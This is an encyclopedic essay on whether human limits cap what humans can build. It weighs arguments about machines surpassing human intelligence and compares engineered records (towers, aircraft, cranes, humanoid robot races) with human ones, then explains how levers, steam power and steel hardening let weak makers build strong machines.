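# Whether human limits cap what humans can build

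## The claim that makers limit what they make

The ceiling claim is the view that people cannot make anything that exceeds them in a given capacity. A capacity here is something a person or an object can do or withstand to a measurable degree, such as speed, hardness or skill at chess. An older, related claim concerns God and his creatures. Today the ceiling claim appears mostly in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), as a reason to think people will never build a machine more intelligent than themselves. Evidence against it is easy to find, since many things people have built are taller, faster, harder and stronger than people. How much this evidence proves is harder to say, because it depends on which version of the claim is meant.

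The claim is intuitive. The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an undated essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, begins with ways that copies fall short of their makers, such as puppets that do not breathe and statues that do not reproduce. Kelly asks where the extra intelligence will come from if people are to make intelligences greater than their own. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a short web essay on machine intelligence, similarly points out that a writer struggles to write a character smarter than himself, because he cannot say how the character would solve a problem that defeats him.

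A novelist is an unusual kind of maker, though, because a novel cannot think, so its author has to come up with every clever line. The designer of a crane, by contrast, does not have to supply the force that lifts the load.

### What the claim can mean

People who defend a ceiling often slide between three different claims, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing.

The performance version of the claim is that a product cannot outperform its maker. In *God and Golem, Inc*, a book of the early 1960s on religion and cybernetics (the study of communication and control in machines and living things), Norbert Wiener asked whether any creator, even a limited one, can play a significant game with his own creature. He had in mind the God of the Book of Job and the inventor who builds a machine to play checkers against. Wiener also recalled the heckler's question of whether God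 can make a stone so heavy that he cannot lift it. This is a paradox only if the maker is omnipotent, since any bricklayer can build a wall too heavy for him to lift.

Even this version of the claim depends on what counts as outperforming. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports several ways in which an AI system can improve on what its human makers gave it, but concedes that in each case the machine makes up for lower quality with greater quantity: AI researchers are weaker than human researchers but don't tire. Its conclusion asks whether a created system can truly surpass its creator or can only "out-grind" him. Some people want to discount a win of that sort when the task is thinking, though nobody discounts the work of a pump that empties a flooded mine by running all night.

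The understanding version holds that a product cannot do what its maker does not understand. The classic text is Ada Lovelace's comment on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of objections to worries about AI, quotes the comment and offers modern AI systems as counterexamples. The comment can also be read as requiring makers to know either the procedure or the result. Knowing the procedure is a much weaker requirement, because someone can know how to order a machine to multiply two twenty-digit numbers without knowing the product. If makers only need to know the procedure, a machine could fully satisfy Lovelace's rule and still produce results that none of its builders expected.

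*Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes and rejects a more recent argument of this kind: human intelligence is a complex system, and we lack the mathematics to model complex systems in general, so we cannot model human intelligence. The post replies that engineers already build larger and more powerful AI models without fundamentally understanding how they work, and that people made the internet and the global economy without being able to model them accurately. The economy is a weaker example than the AI models, because no one designed it.

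*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) uses parody to attack the same reasoning. The spoof, dated April 1, takes arguments against machine superintelligence and replaces "intelligence" with "size". One of its arguments is that nobody will ever build a machine larger than a human being because biologists cannot fully explain how a fertilised egg grows into a large adult. The conclusion is absurd, so "we do not understand it, therefore we cannot surpass it" is not a valid form of argument. A defender can still reply that surpassing human intelligence requires understanding in a way that surpassing human size does not, but must then explain why.

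The content version holds that a product cannot contain more than its maker put into it. Wiener raises it when he says that a creature would seem to draw all its possibilities of action from its creator, which makes it odd that the creature could ever win against its creator. W. Ross Ashby, another cyberneticist, imagined medieval engineers reasoning the same way about the work a man puts into a machine. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) quotes the logician Kurt Gödel's remark that a creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures, because they can have only the ones he gave them. Gödel's remark combines two versions of the claim. It starts from a premise about content (the creature has only what it received) and draws a conclusion about understanding (the creator knows all of it). This step is open to doubt for the same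 reason that Lovelace's sentence is ambiguous. A person who lays down the rules of a game has in a sense given the game all its properties, but may know very few of them.

The three versions are independent. An engineer may fully understand a crane that lifts a thousand times what he can, which refutes the performance version but not the understanding version. Bakers raised bread for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, so the understanding version can fail while the performance version still holds. The content version is the hardest to test because it has no definite meaning until someone specifies what quantity "more" refers to.

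### Which ability, and whose

The performance version compares two easily confused abilities: performing ability, which is being able to do a thing oneself, and design ability, which is being able to build something that does it. Champion sprinters and motorcycle designers are rarely the same people. Kelly similarly observes that a chess program that beats the world champion must play better than any of its programmers, who are not chess masters.

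*Continually self-improving AI* defines a continually self-improving AI as one that can improve itself better than its human creators can improve it. This definition compares design ability and expressly includes no claim that the AI is stronger than people at anything else.

For most capacities, the distinction between performing and designing explains how a product can exceed its maker, because designing a crane doesn't require the ability to lift what it lifts. Intelligence is a harder case because designing is itself intellectual work, so the two abilities overlap. A defender of the ceiling can therefore argue that a designer's intelligence limits what he can design, and so limits the intelligence of the product. It is plausible that a designer's intelligence limits what he can design, but the argument so far doesn't show that this limit is at or below his own level of intelligence, as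 the ceiling claim requires.

The word "maker" is also ambiguous, because almost nothing of consequence has one maker. A car designer uses tools and tables of strengths and melting points that other people made, and earlier designers have already rejected most of the bad designs. The AI researcher François Chollet denies that any intelligent entity has ever designed anything smarter than itself. The personal blog *Morning Coffee* responds with the example of the AI model Claude Opus, and asks how many of its designers could write an essay on Chaucer, pass the law-school admission test and also out-program nearly every software engineer. This compares the model with its designers one at a time. Comparing it with the whole company, including its libraries and computers, would be a much harder test.

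Whether a machine can outdo any group of people depends on the capacity being compared. Enough people pulling on ropes can drag what a bulldozer pushes, so a bulldozer outdoes only a person or a modest crowd. An aircraft outruns humanity as a whole, because a thousand runners arrive no sooner than the fastest of them. It is not obvious whether problem-solving is more like strength or speed, since adding people helps with some problems but not others.

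It is also too generous to the maker to count the product among his own tools. The ceiling claim could then never fail, so it would give no information about what can be built. Garfinkel and colleagues illustrate this with a mock argument that no machine could ever be larger than "that same machine and a human together", which is true, but would be true of anything.

The number of makers matters even in formal work. Alexander considers idealised machines that only list truths, and ranks them by the ordinals they can recognise (numbers that continue the counting sequence past infinity). A designer who knows a machine's full code, and knows that the mathematical statements it lists are all true, can describe an ordinal larger than any the machine recognises, so the designer ranks higher. Alexander points out that this argument for a ceiling doesn't apply if two designers each write part of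 the code and keep it secret from each other, because neither knows the whole. Large engineering projects are often in roughly that position without any secrecy, because no single person can keep track of all the details.

### The argument from skyscrapers and bulldozers

The best-known short reply to the claim that makers limit what they make is *Human level is not the limit*, by AISafety.info, a team of specialists and volunteers who write introductory material about the risks of AI. It opens by noting that people have built skyscrapers much larger than themselves, bulldozers much stronger, airplanes much faster and bridges much sturdier. It then argues that we can similarly expect machines to end up far better than people at solving intellectual problems of every kind.

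Written out with the missing steps, the argument looks like this:

1. People have built things that exceed any person in size, strength and speed.
2. So a maker's own level in a capacity does not, in general, set a ceiling on the product's level in that capacity.
3. General problem-solving resembles size, strength and speed in whatever it was that let people build past their own level.
4. So people may be able to build machines that exceed them at general problem-solving.

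Line 2 follows from line 1. Let C(x) be the amount of capacity C that x has. The universal ceiling claim says that C(p) ≤ C(m) for every capacity C, every maker m and every product p of that maker. A single exception makes this claim false, and an aircraft is one because it is faster than its maker.

The aircraft example shows that a product can exceed its maker in at least one capacity. It has no bearing on the narrower claim that no product can exceed its maker in intelligence, which a person can consistently hold while rejecting the general claim.

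People do retreat in this way. In Mind Matters' *Sorry, AI can't do our thinking for us* (2019), an interviewer asks Robert J. Marks, director of the Walter Bradley Center, whether AI could eventually outsmart humans. Marks says his calculator humbles him at addition, but he rejects the idea that programs could become smarter and write better programs, which would write better ones in turn. Garfinkel and colleagues parody this kind of retreat in a footnote to their spoof, where they admit that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions" but say the real issue is some more general notion of largeness. The joke is a fair warning against narrowing a claim just to avoid counterexamples, but it does not show that the narrower claim is false. A sceptic with an independent reason for treating intelligence differently may properly narrow the claim.

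### What the step to intelligence needs

The whole argument then depends on line 3, which assumes that intelligence can be compared at all and requires at least two other things to be true.

Humans can build something more intelligent than themselves only if there is room above the human level. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), a sceptical paper about runaway machine intelligence, finds no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or close to a limit, and equally little reason why any limit must lie far beyond it. AISafety.info is more confident that there is room, for reasons that don't depend on the analogy. Evolution cannot plan ahead, and the human head had to fit through the birth canal, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse. Signals in a computer can travel at millions of times the speed of signals in a brain. Operators can also copy a finished system as easily as a file.

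Even if minds greater than ours are possible, people may not be able to build them. In his essay, Kelly accepts that people have built machines that run faster, see further and calculate quicker than they do, but he still thinks this question is open. He says a frog could not invent a mind greater than a frog's, and a chimpanzee probably could not invent one greater than a chimpanzee's. He suspects that inventing a superior mind takes some threshold of intelligence, and he complains that people assume, without proof, that humanity has crossed it. His survey of the evidence is out of date, because he was writing when the only hint of success he could find was the chess computer Deep Blue. His logical point still holds, though, because minds greater than a frog's plainly exist, so a species can be well below the maximum and still be unable to build a mind greater than its own.

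The advantages on AISafety.info's list bear on whether people could build a system more capable than themselves, as well as on whether such a system is possible. Once a system could reason about as well as a person, faster hardware and more copies would extend what it can do without anyone inventing a better way of thinking. Its designers would need to do less than in Kelly's picture, though they would still have to build that first system. A critic could also say that the system would outperform its makers only by doing more work, not by thinking better.

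## How far engineered objects exceed the human body

AISafety.info gives no measurements for its skyscrapers, bulldozers, airplanes and bridges. The table below gives figures for similar comparisons. Most of the human figures are records, because the ceiling claim is about what any person can do, and averages would exaggerate the machines' advantage. The years show when the person or machine reached each figure. The article calls bridges "sturdier", which does not refer to a single quantity. The closest measurable quantities are hardness and load.

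| Capacity | Human figure | Engineered figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 2.72 m (Robert Wadlow, 1940) | 828 m (Burj Khalifa, 2010) | 304 |
| Speed on land | 44.7 km/h (Usain Bolt, 2009) | 1,228 km/h (ThrustSSC, a jet car, 1997) | 27 |
| Speed in air | 44.7 km/h | 3,530 km/h (SR-71 aircraft, 1976) | 79 |
| Speed in space | 44.7 km/h | 692,000 km/h (Parker Solar Probe, 2024) | 15,500 |
| Hardness | about 3.4 GPa (tooth enamel) | about 7.8 GPa (hardened steel) | 2.3 |
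| Hardness | about 3.4 GPa | about 100 GPa (synthetic diamond) | 29 |
| Hardness | about 3.4 GPa | 155 GPa (hexagonal diamond, 2025) | 45 |
| Load lifted | 510 kg (Hafþór Björnsson, 2025) | 20,133 tonnes (Taisun crane, 2008) | 39,500 |
| Power held for an hour | about 400 W (elite cyclist) | about 80 MW (large ship's diesel) | 200,000 |
| Time without rest | 18.9 days (Robert McDonald, 1986) | 48 years (Voyager 2, 1977 to 2025) | 930 |
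| Half-marathon on two legs | 56 min 51 s (Yomif Kejelcha, 2026) | 50 min 26 s (Honor's Lightning robot, 2026) | 1.13 |
| 100 metres on two legs | 9.58 s (Usain Bolt, 2009) | 8.64 s (Tiangong Ultra robot, 2026) | 1.11 |

The largest speed ratio uses Bolt's time between 60 and 80 metres in his world-record race in Berlin. He passed the two marks after 6.31 and 7.92 seconds, so he ran those 20 metres in 1.61 seconds.

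- 20 m ÷ 1.61 s = 12.42 m/s
- 12.42 m/s × 3.6 = 44.7 km/h
- 692,000 km/h ÷ 44.7 km/h ≈ 15,500

Dividing by Bolt's average speed over the whole race, 37.6 km/h, would give a ratio of about 18,400, which doesn't change the argument.

Ratios from different rows can't be used to compare difficulty. Engineers reached a factor of 79 in the air fifty years before they reached a factor of 1.13 over a half-marathon with a legged machine.

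### Height and speed

Wadlow, an American who died in 1940, is the tallest person on record. The Burj Khalifa in Dubai is 304 times his height and nearly 490 times the height of a 1.7-metre man. About 244 metres of the building are above its highest occupied floor, but without them it would still be more than 200 times Wadlow's height.

The Burj Khalifa remains the tallest building in late 2026, ahead of the unfinished Jeddah Tower in Saudi Arabia. Kim (2026), in *Future world's tallest building about to hit major construction milestone*, reported that the Jeddah Tower had reached 484 metres and 121 floors at the end of October, and it had not yet reached 500 metres at the start of December, according to TradeArabia's *Jeddah Tower on track for two major milestones* (2026). The planned height is about 1,000 metres, and Gulf News' *Jeddah Tower crosses 116 floors, aims for completion by end-2028*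 (2026) gives 1,008. The contractor expects the tower to pass the Burj Khalifa around the third quarter of 2028, according to Kim (2026), in *Future world's tallest tower faces El Niño challenge*, though wind slowed the work for much of the summer of 2026 and may stop it for a week or two in 2027. The tower's backer promised in 2011 to build it in 36 months, but Gulf News reports that work stopped at 63 floors in 2018 and resumed only in January 2025.

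A tower's height is only loosely comparable to a person's. A person enlarged 304 times in every direction would weigh 304³ times as much, but their bones would have only 304² times the cross-section. Every square centimetre of bone would bear 304 times its usual load and would break. Builders avoid this problem because they can choose a different shape and different materials, and because a tower, unlike a body, doesn't have to move.

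The speed records also depend on favourable conditions. ThrustSSC needed a long, flat desert in Nevada and burned about 18 litres of fuel a second at full power. It could not have turned tightly enough to follow the bend of a running track. The SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft, needed a runway and refuelling from tanker aircraft.

In the case of the Parker Solar Probe, most of the speed did not come from an engine at all. NASA launched the probe in 2018 to study the Sun's outer atmosphere. On 24 December 2024 it passed 6.1 million kilometres above the Sun's surface at 692,000 km/h, or 192 km/s. An object that starts at rest at distance R from the Sun's centre and falls to distance r reaches the speed

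v = √(2GM(1/r − 1/R)),

where G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the Sun. With R set to the Earth's distance (149.6 million km) and r to the probe's (about 6.86 million km from the centre), v comes out at about 192 km/s. A stone that someone let go at the Earth's distance would therefore pass the same point about as fast as the probe did.

The hard part was getting the probe to fall towards the Sun. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 km/s, and anything launched from it shares that sideways motion, which keeps it in orbit far from the Sun. The mission's engineers removed enough of this motion with a powerful rocket and seven passes by Venus, whose gravity bent the probe's path and slowed it down. They also built a shield that let the instruments survive the heat. The probe did travel 15,500 times as fast as Bolt, but its speed reflects how well the engineers used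 the Sun's gravity much more than any power they built into the probe. Gravity also makes a falling skydiver several times faster than Bolt.

### Hardness

Hardness is a material's resistance to permanent denting. It differs from strength, which is the stress the material can bear before it gives way, and from toughness, which is its resistance to the spread of a crack.

In the Vickers test, an operator presses a square-based diamond pyramid into a polished surface with a known force, usually for 10 to 15 seconds. The operator then removes the pyramid and measures the two diagonals of the dent under a microscope. The Vickers hardness, written HV, is the force divided by the area of contact between the pyramid and the material.

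Opposite faces of the pyramid stand at 136° to each other. If d is the average of the two diagonals, the sides of the square dent have length d/√2, and its four sloping faces have a total area of d²/(2 sin 68°). Dividing the force by this area gives

HV = 2F sin 68° / d² ≈ 1.854 F / d²,

with F in kilograms-force and d in millimetres. One unit of Vickers hardness is about 0.0098 gigapascals (GPa), the unit in the table.

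If a load of one kilogram-force leaves a dent measuring 0.050 mm from corner to corner, the hardness is 1.854 ÷ 0.050², or about 742, which is typical of hardened steel. The same load would leave a dent of about 0.073 mm in enamel at 350 HV and about 0.014 mm in diamond at 10,000 HV. Hardness is inversely proportional to the square of the diagonal, so a material four times as hard shows a dent half as wide under the same load.

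Published hardness values for tooth enamel range from about 3 to 6 GPa, depending on the tooth, the depth and the method. Even at the lower end, enamel is harder than the mild steel in a building's frame. Steel becomes harder than enamel only after heat treatment, and a ball bearing, at around 800 HV, is little more than twice as hard as a tooth.

Diamond is far harder than either. Ordinary diamond, natural or synthetic, has its carbon atoms in a cubic arrangement, and physicists had long predicted that a hexagonal arrangement would be harder still. In February 2025 a team from Jilin University in China reported in *Nature Materials* that it had made hexagonal diamond with a hardness of 155 GPa by compressing and heating graphite. That figure is uncertain because it comes from small samples and because an indenter made of ordinary diamond may itself deform when pressed into something harder.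 The comparison with the body doesn't depend on it, since ordinary diamond is already about 29 times as hard as enamel.

A hard material can still be a poor one to build with. A sharp blow in the right direction splits a diamond, and cracks spread through diamond far more easily than through structural steel. So engineers usually put diamond on the cutting edge of a tool and make the body from something tougher. Teeth are built similarly, with a thin layer of brittle enamel over dentine, which is softer and resists cracks better.

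### Lifting and endurance

Björnsson, an Icelandic strongman, deadlifted 510 kg in Birmingham in September 2025. The deadlift is a fair comparison because it allows a person to raise close to the most weight they can lift from the floor by hand. In April 2008, the Taisun crane at a shipyard in Yantai, China, raised a barge and its water ballast, which together weighed 20,133 tonnes, about 39,500 times Björnsson's lift. However, the crane is a fixed frame over a dock, so unlike a person it cannot move to another site.

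Endurance is harder to compare, because a person's power output falls as the task gets longer. A top cyclist can sustain about 400 watts for an hour, while a labourer manages about 75 watts through a working day. The largest version of the Wärtsilä RT-flex96C, a diesel engine for container ships, delivers about 80 megawatts, which is 200,000 times the cyclist's output and more than a million times the labourer's. At that output, the engine burns well over ten tonnes of fuel an hour and needs a crew to look after it.

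In 2019 Caitlin Thurber and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that, over months, people can expend energy at only about 2.5 times their resting rate. They based this on measurements of runners who crossed the United States and of other endurance athletes. People can exceed this rate for days or weeks, but they lose weight. The researchers suggest that the gut cannot absorb energy fast enough, a limit with no equivalent in a machine with a fuel line.

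For time without rest, the table compares Guinness World Records' last record for staying awake with the American spacecraft Voyager 2. Robert McDonald set that record at 18 days, 21 hours and 40 minutes, and Guinness no longer accepts attempts because of the danger to health. Voyager 2 left the Earth in August 1977 and was still sending data 48 years later.

The result depends heavily on what counts as rest, because a person's heart and lungs keep working during sleep. Jeanne Calment of France lived for 122 years, and at 70 beats a minute her heart would have beaten about 4.5 billion times. Measured by continuous operation, the human record is more than twice Voyager's, and the ratio of Voyager's record to the human one falls from 930 to about 0.4. Some church clocks have run longer than any human heart, but clockmakers have replaced their worn parts.

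Neither Voyager spacecraft has run without human help. Their plutonium power sources weaken every year, so controllers have switched off one instrument after another. A memory chip failed on Voyager 1 in late 2023, and the spacecraft sent back unusable data for about five months, until engineers 24 billion kilometres away moved the affected code to other parts of its memory by radio.

### Robots on a human course

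Someone who believes that human limits cap what humans can build could object that most of these machines don't perform the same task as humans. A car uses wheels and an aircraft uses wings, so neither beats a runner at running. Two races in Beijing better address this objection, because the machines had to cover a half-marathon course (21.0975 km) on two legs.

Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, won Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoid robots on 19 April 2025 in 2 hours 40 minutes and 42 seconds. The men's winner in the human race that day took 1 hour 2 minutes, Smithsonian magazine reported. The robot's time was within the cut-off of 3 hours 10 minutes for human runners.

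The race rules were generous. Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon to Be Held in Beijing E-Town!* (2025) announced that teams could use remote control, change batteries and send in substitute robots, with a ten-minute penalty for each substitute. CGTN (2025) described another penalty for any robot that did not change its batteries at a supply station.

People also helped the robots during the race. According to Bloomberg's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025), a man with a signalling device on his lower back ran ahead of Tiangong Ultra so it could copy his movements. Operators with joysticks ran beside most of the others, and some robots were on leashes. Tiangong Ultra fell once and used three batteries, though Smithsonian magazine reported that its operators changed them three times, which would mean it used four.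 One robot crossed the line third but dropped to fourth because its team had used three substitutes and collected more than an hour of penalties. The team complained that the organisers had changed the rule. Bloomberg counted four finishers out of 21 within the four hours allowed, and later reports give six finishers in all.

A year later, on 19 April 2026, Lightning, a robot from the Chinese smartphone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes 26 seconds, less than a third of the previous winning time. More than 100 teams took part, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), and the robots set off 30 seconds apart. A judge in a golf cart followed each one and logged battery changes, rule violations and penalties.

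Another Honor robot, under remote control, covered the course faster, in 48 minutes 19 seconds. To encourage autonomous navigation, the organisers multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, so this one became 57 minutes 59 seconds. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that about 40 per cent of the robots navigated by themselves. The winner was probably one of them, although Semafor's *China’s robot half marathon shows off humanoid advances* (2026) describes it as remotely controlled. Associated Press describes two separate robots, and under the scoring rule the slower one could have won only if it was autonomous.

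The autonomous robot Lightning still had help. Before the race, Beijing Municipal Government (2025) announced that the organisers would give each team an assistant for mapping the course and for communications. Near the end, Lightning ran into a barricade and fell, and people helped it up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026).

On race day the human world record was 57 minutes 20 seconds, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had run in Lisbon the month before. Yomif Kejelcha of Ethiopia lowered it to 56 minutes 51 seconds in Buenos Aires on 23 August, according to World Athletics' *Kejelcha regains world half marathon record with 56:51 in Buenos Aires* (2026). Serrano reported in November, in *Kejelcha recupera el récord mundial de medio maratón oficial* (2026), that the federation had ratified the time. Lightning's time is still 6 minutes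 25 seconds faster than Kejelcha's.

Robots also beat the human sprint records that August, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026). It won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, against Wayde van Niekerk's human record of 43.03, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). The previous year's winning time over 100 metres was much longer, at 21.50 seconds according to The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026), which draws on Reuters, or "over 12 seconds" according to Global Times.

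The robots had more trouble stopping. In an early heat, Tiangong Ultra and Lightning both ran into a thick mat at the finish. Tiangong Ultra stumbled into the crowd, and Lightning collapsed and left on a stretcher. Before the games, Honor had lengthened Lightning's legs by 10 cm, to 1.05 metres. A human athlete cannot do this, and World Athletics even limits road runners' shoe soles to a thickness of 40 millimetres.

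These races weaken the objection about wheels and wings, since the robots ran the same distances as people on two legs. But outrunning a person does not make a robot as useful as that person. The roboticist Alan Fern told the New York Times, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine, that the half-marathon mostly reflected the state of Chinese hardware manufacturing and that the harder question was how to turn such a capability into productivity.

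### What bodies still do better

In lectures in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann compared the human nervous system with the computers of his day, which used vacuum tubes as switches. He accepted that engineers' materials often have higher tensile strength than living ones, but thought this irrelevant. Unlike a short-circuited vacuum tube, a damaged membrane rebuilds itself. Living materials also combine mechanical stability, suitable electrical properties and reliability, whereas he thought engineers were accepting mechanically unsound designs to get the electrical properties they wanted.

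He estimated roughly how reliable components must be if a single wrong action by any of them would stop the whole system. A brain with 10¹⁰ neurons, each firing ten times a second, performs 2 × 10²⁰ actions in 60 years (about 2 × 10⁹ seconds). For the brain to last that long, each neuron could fail no more than about once in 2 × 10²⁰ firings. A computer with 5,000 tubes, each acting 100,000 times a second, would need an error rate of about one in 10¹³ just to run for seven hours.

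Von Neumann doubted that tubes or neurons were that reliable. He concluded that living things must be able to keep working despite errors, by ignoring those that don't matter and routing around parts that have failed. Computer designers instead made their machines stop at the first error so that an engineer could find it. Modern machines have narrowed this difference, since computer memories correct many of their own errors and the Voyagers carry backup systems. But the Voyagers' designers had to provide the spare parts in advance, and a spacecraft cannot grow new ones the way skin heals a cut.

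The body's ability to repair itself also has gaps. Enamel, the hardest substance in the body, is one of the few tissues the body cannot replace, because the cells that make it die before the tooth comes through the gum. Saliva can restore some lost mineral, but a dentist has to repair a cavity.

Von Neumann estimated that a vacuum tube used about 200,000 times as much energy per switching action as a neuron, and he expected early transistors to remain about 10,000 times worse. In the same lectures, he warned that predictions about the limits of machines could sound ridiculous within five years. A transistor in a modern chip uses far less energy per switching action than he estimated for a neuron. But as he pointed out, a neuron does more than switch on and off, so this doesn't show that a chip does the work of a brain with less energy.

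He also argued that calling an automaton good or bad, or fast or slow, is meaningless without specifying its surroundings. Humans are well suited to the Earth's surface but not to the sea floor or to 1,000 °C. The sun-facing side of the Parker probe's shield reached nearly that temperature in December 2024, but the probe could not travel over land. The SR-71's panels fitted loosely on the ground and leaked fuel, because they sealed only once the heat of fast flight expanded them. So each ratio in the table applies to one kind of surroundings, usually the kind that suited the machine.

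Machines still trail the human body in several ways, most clearly in healing. A body also grows stronger with use, because muscle and bone add tissue in response to heavy loads, while a crane only wears. Refuelling is simple too. A 60 kg runner uses roughly 1,270 kilocalories on a half-marathon, carries them from the start in muscle, liver and fat, and can replace them afterwards from almost any food. People can button a child's coat or find a key in a full bag by touch, and robots are still slower and clumsier at such work, especially with soft or unfamiliar objects.

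The widest gap may be in the range of tasks each can do. One person can run, lift, climb a ladder and thread a needle, but almost every row of the table lists a different engineered object. Tiangong Ultra has narrowed this gap somewhat. Besides its two sprint titles, it cleared 2.88 metres in a standing high jump, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026). The best human running jump is 2.45 metres. However, several teams entered Tiangong robots at those games, so the marks may not all belong to one machine.

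## How weak and inexact makers build strong and exact machines

The people who built the machines in the table above can each sustain about 75 watts through a working day, and the hardest parts of their bodies are their teeth. The usual explanation for their achievements is that they have tools. *English and American Tool Builders* (Roe, 1916) begins with Thomas Carlyle's description of man as a tool-using animal, "weak in himself, and of small stature". But weak people also had to make the tools, and how they did it differs for power, for strength and hardness, and for accuracy.

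### Power

A lever is a rigid bar that turns about a fixed point, the pivot. A push of force F₁ at distance d₁ from the pivot balances a load F₂ at distance d₂ when

F₁d₁ = F₂d₂.

Even a plank resting on a stone can exert more force than any person. If one side of the plank is ten times as long as the other, a push equal to the weight of 50 kg on the long side can raise 500 kg on the short side, nearly as much as Björnsson's record deadlift.

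The extra force costs distance. The hand has to travel ten times as far as the load, so raising the load by 10 cm takes a metre of pushing. Work is force multiplied by the distance moved in the direction of the force, and it is the same at both ends of the bar:

- 490 N × 1 m = 490 joules from the hand
- 4,900 N × 0.1 m = 490 joules to the load

Pulleys, gears and screws also conserve work, but friction makes every real machine deliver slightly less than it receives.

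With enough gearing, a labourer could lift even the Taisun crane's record load. Raising those 20,133 tonnes by one metre takes about 197 million joules, so at 75 watts he would need about 91 eight-hour days. Gearing multiplies his force but not his power, which is the work he does per second. A crossbow increases power, but only briefly. An archer who winds the string for 30 seconds and releases it in a hundredth of a second multiplies his power by up to 3,000, but the bolt carries no more energy than he put in.

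Ashby supposed that medieval engineers, who knew the lever, the cog and the pulley, must often have reasoned that since no machine worked by a man could give out more work than he put in, no machine could ever amplify a man's power. He quotes no medieval engineer, and water mills already contradicted the conclusion. A miller spent perhaps a few hundred joules raising a sluice gate, and the stream then turned his wheel with a kilowatt or more for as long as it flowed. The premise is true, but the conclusion follows only if the man is the machine's sole source of energy.

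In his 1956 essay "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (the first article in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his collected papers), Ashby gave the counterexample of a stoker who keeps all the wheels of a factory turning by shovelling coal. In the first stage, the stoker lifts coal into the furnace. In the second, the coal burns, raises steam and drives the machinery. Each stage conserves energy, but the amounts of energy in the two stages are largely independent.

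Ashby gives no figures for the two stages, but they are easy to estimate for one kilogram of coal and a steam engine that turns 10 per cent of the heat into work, a reasonable figure for a good factory engine of the late nineteenth century:

- Lifting the coal one metre: 1 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 1 m = 9.81 joules
- Burning it: about 25 million joules
- Work from the engine: 10 per cent of that, or 2.5 million joules
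- Ratio: 2,500,000 ÷ 9.81 ≈ 255,000

The ratio is large even for a very inefficient engine. Thomas Newcomen's engines, which pumped water out of mines from 1712, turned about half a per cent of the heat into work, and the same calculation gives a ratio of nearly 13,000. For a modern coal-fired power station, which converts around 40 per cent, the ratio is about a million.

This calculation overstates the gain because it leaves out the work the stoker does to move his shovel and his own body, and the work of digging the coal. Suppose a miner works at 75 watts for eight hours and produces a tonne of coal, very roughly what a British miner managed in the nineteenth century. He does about 2.16 million joules of work, or 2,160 joules per kilogram of coal. Even with his labour included, the engine does more than 1,100 times the work the two men put in.

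Energy is still conserved. The stoker's 9.81 joules never reach the factory wheels, which run on heat from the reaction of coal with oxygen. Plants stored that energy from sunlight, mostly around 300 million years ago.

Ashby estimated that a workman of his day had a thousand horsepower available, while his muscles could supply about a tenth of one horsepower. To deliver a thousand horsepower, the engine in the example would burn about 1.1 tonnes of coal an hour. Lifting that coal one metre would take an average of only three watts.

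Ashby also described the method more generally, using the example of an engineer who wants to raise ore from a mine but isn't strong enough. The engineer looks for a system that will change from low entropy to high on its own, entropy being roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out. Hot steam beside cold water is such a system. He then connects it to the ore with pistons and ropes so that the steam's change raises the ore. He has to supply the connection and a little effort to start and control it, but the system supplies the power.

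However, the connection has to withstand the power that passes through it. A steam engine needs a cylinder that won't burst and a piston that fits, so engineers could build powerful machines only once they had strong materials and a way to shape them accurately.

### Strength and hardness

A solid resists force because of the bonds between its atoms. In diamond, each carbon atom shares a pair of electrons with each of four neighbours, and a dent can form only if many of these bonds break or bend severely. Someone making a diamond only has to get the atoms into the right arrangement, because the strength comes from the bonds, which are the same as in a diamond formed underground.

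Arrangement matters even more in metals, because most are far weaker than their bonds would allow. In 1926 the physicist Yakov Frenkel calculated the stress at which one layer of atoms in a perfect crystal should slide over the next. For iron, his formula gives about 13 GPa, but soft iron deforms permanently at less than a hundredth of that. G. I. Taylor, Egon Orowan and Michael Polanyi each explained the difference in 1934. Real crystals contain dislocations, lines along which a layer of atoms ends. A dislocation lets one layer slide over another a row at a time, much as someone can move a heavy carpet by pushing a wrinkle across it.

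A smith hardens steel by making it difficult for dislocations to move. He heats the steel to about 800 °C, where the iron atoms rearrange to leave more room for carbon atoms between them. If the steel cools slowly, the iron returns to its old arrangement and most of the carbon separates out. If the smith plunges it into water, the carbon has no time to leave, and it distorts the crystal so much that dislocations can barely move. This can raise the hardness of a tool steel from about 200 HV to about 800 HV in a few seconds. Smiths were hardening steel this way thousands of years before anyone knew about dislocations.

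Hardening also explains how people can make objects harder than the tools that shaped them. A file-maker cuts the teeth while the steel is soft and hardens the file afterwards. The finished file will cut soft steel of the same composition. A tool has to be harder than the workpiece only while it is cutting, so makers who lack a harder tool can shape the workpiece before hardening it.

Makers can also strengthen a material by removing flaws, because stress concentrates around holes and cracks. The English engineer Joseph Whitworth (1803–1887) wanted tougher steel for guns, but gas bubbles left holes in the metal as it set. According to an obituary reproduced in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*, he squeezed the steel while it was still molten, at six tons per square inch, and the escaping gas burned at the top of the mould. An eight-foot cylinder shrank to seven feet in five minutes. Others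 had compressed molten metal before him, by the same account.

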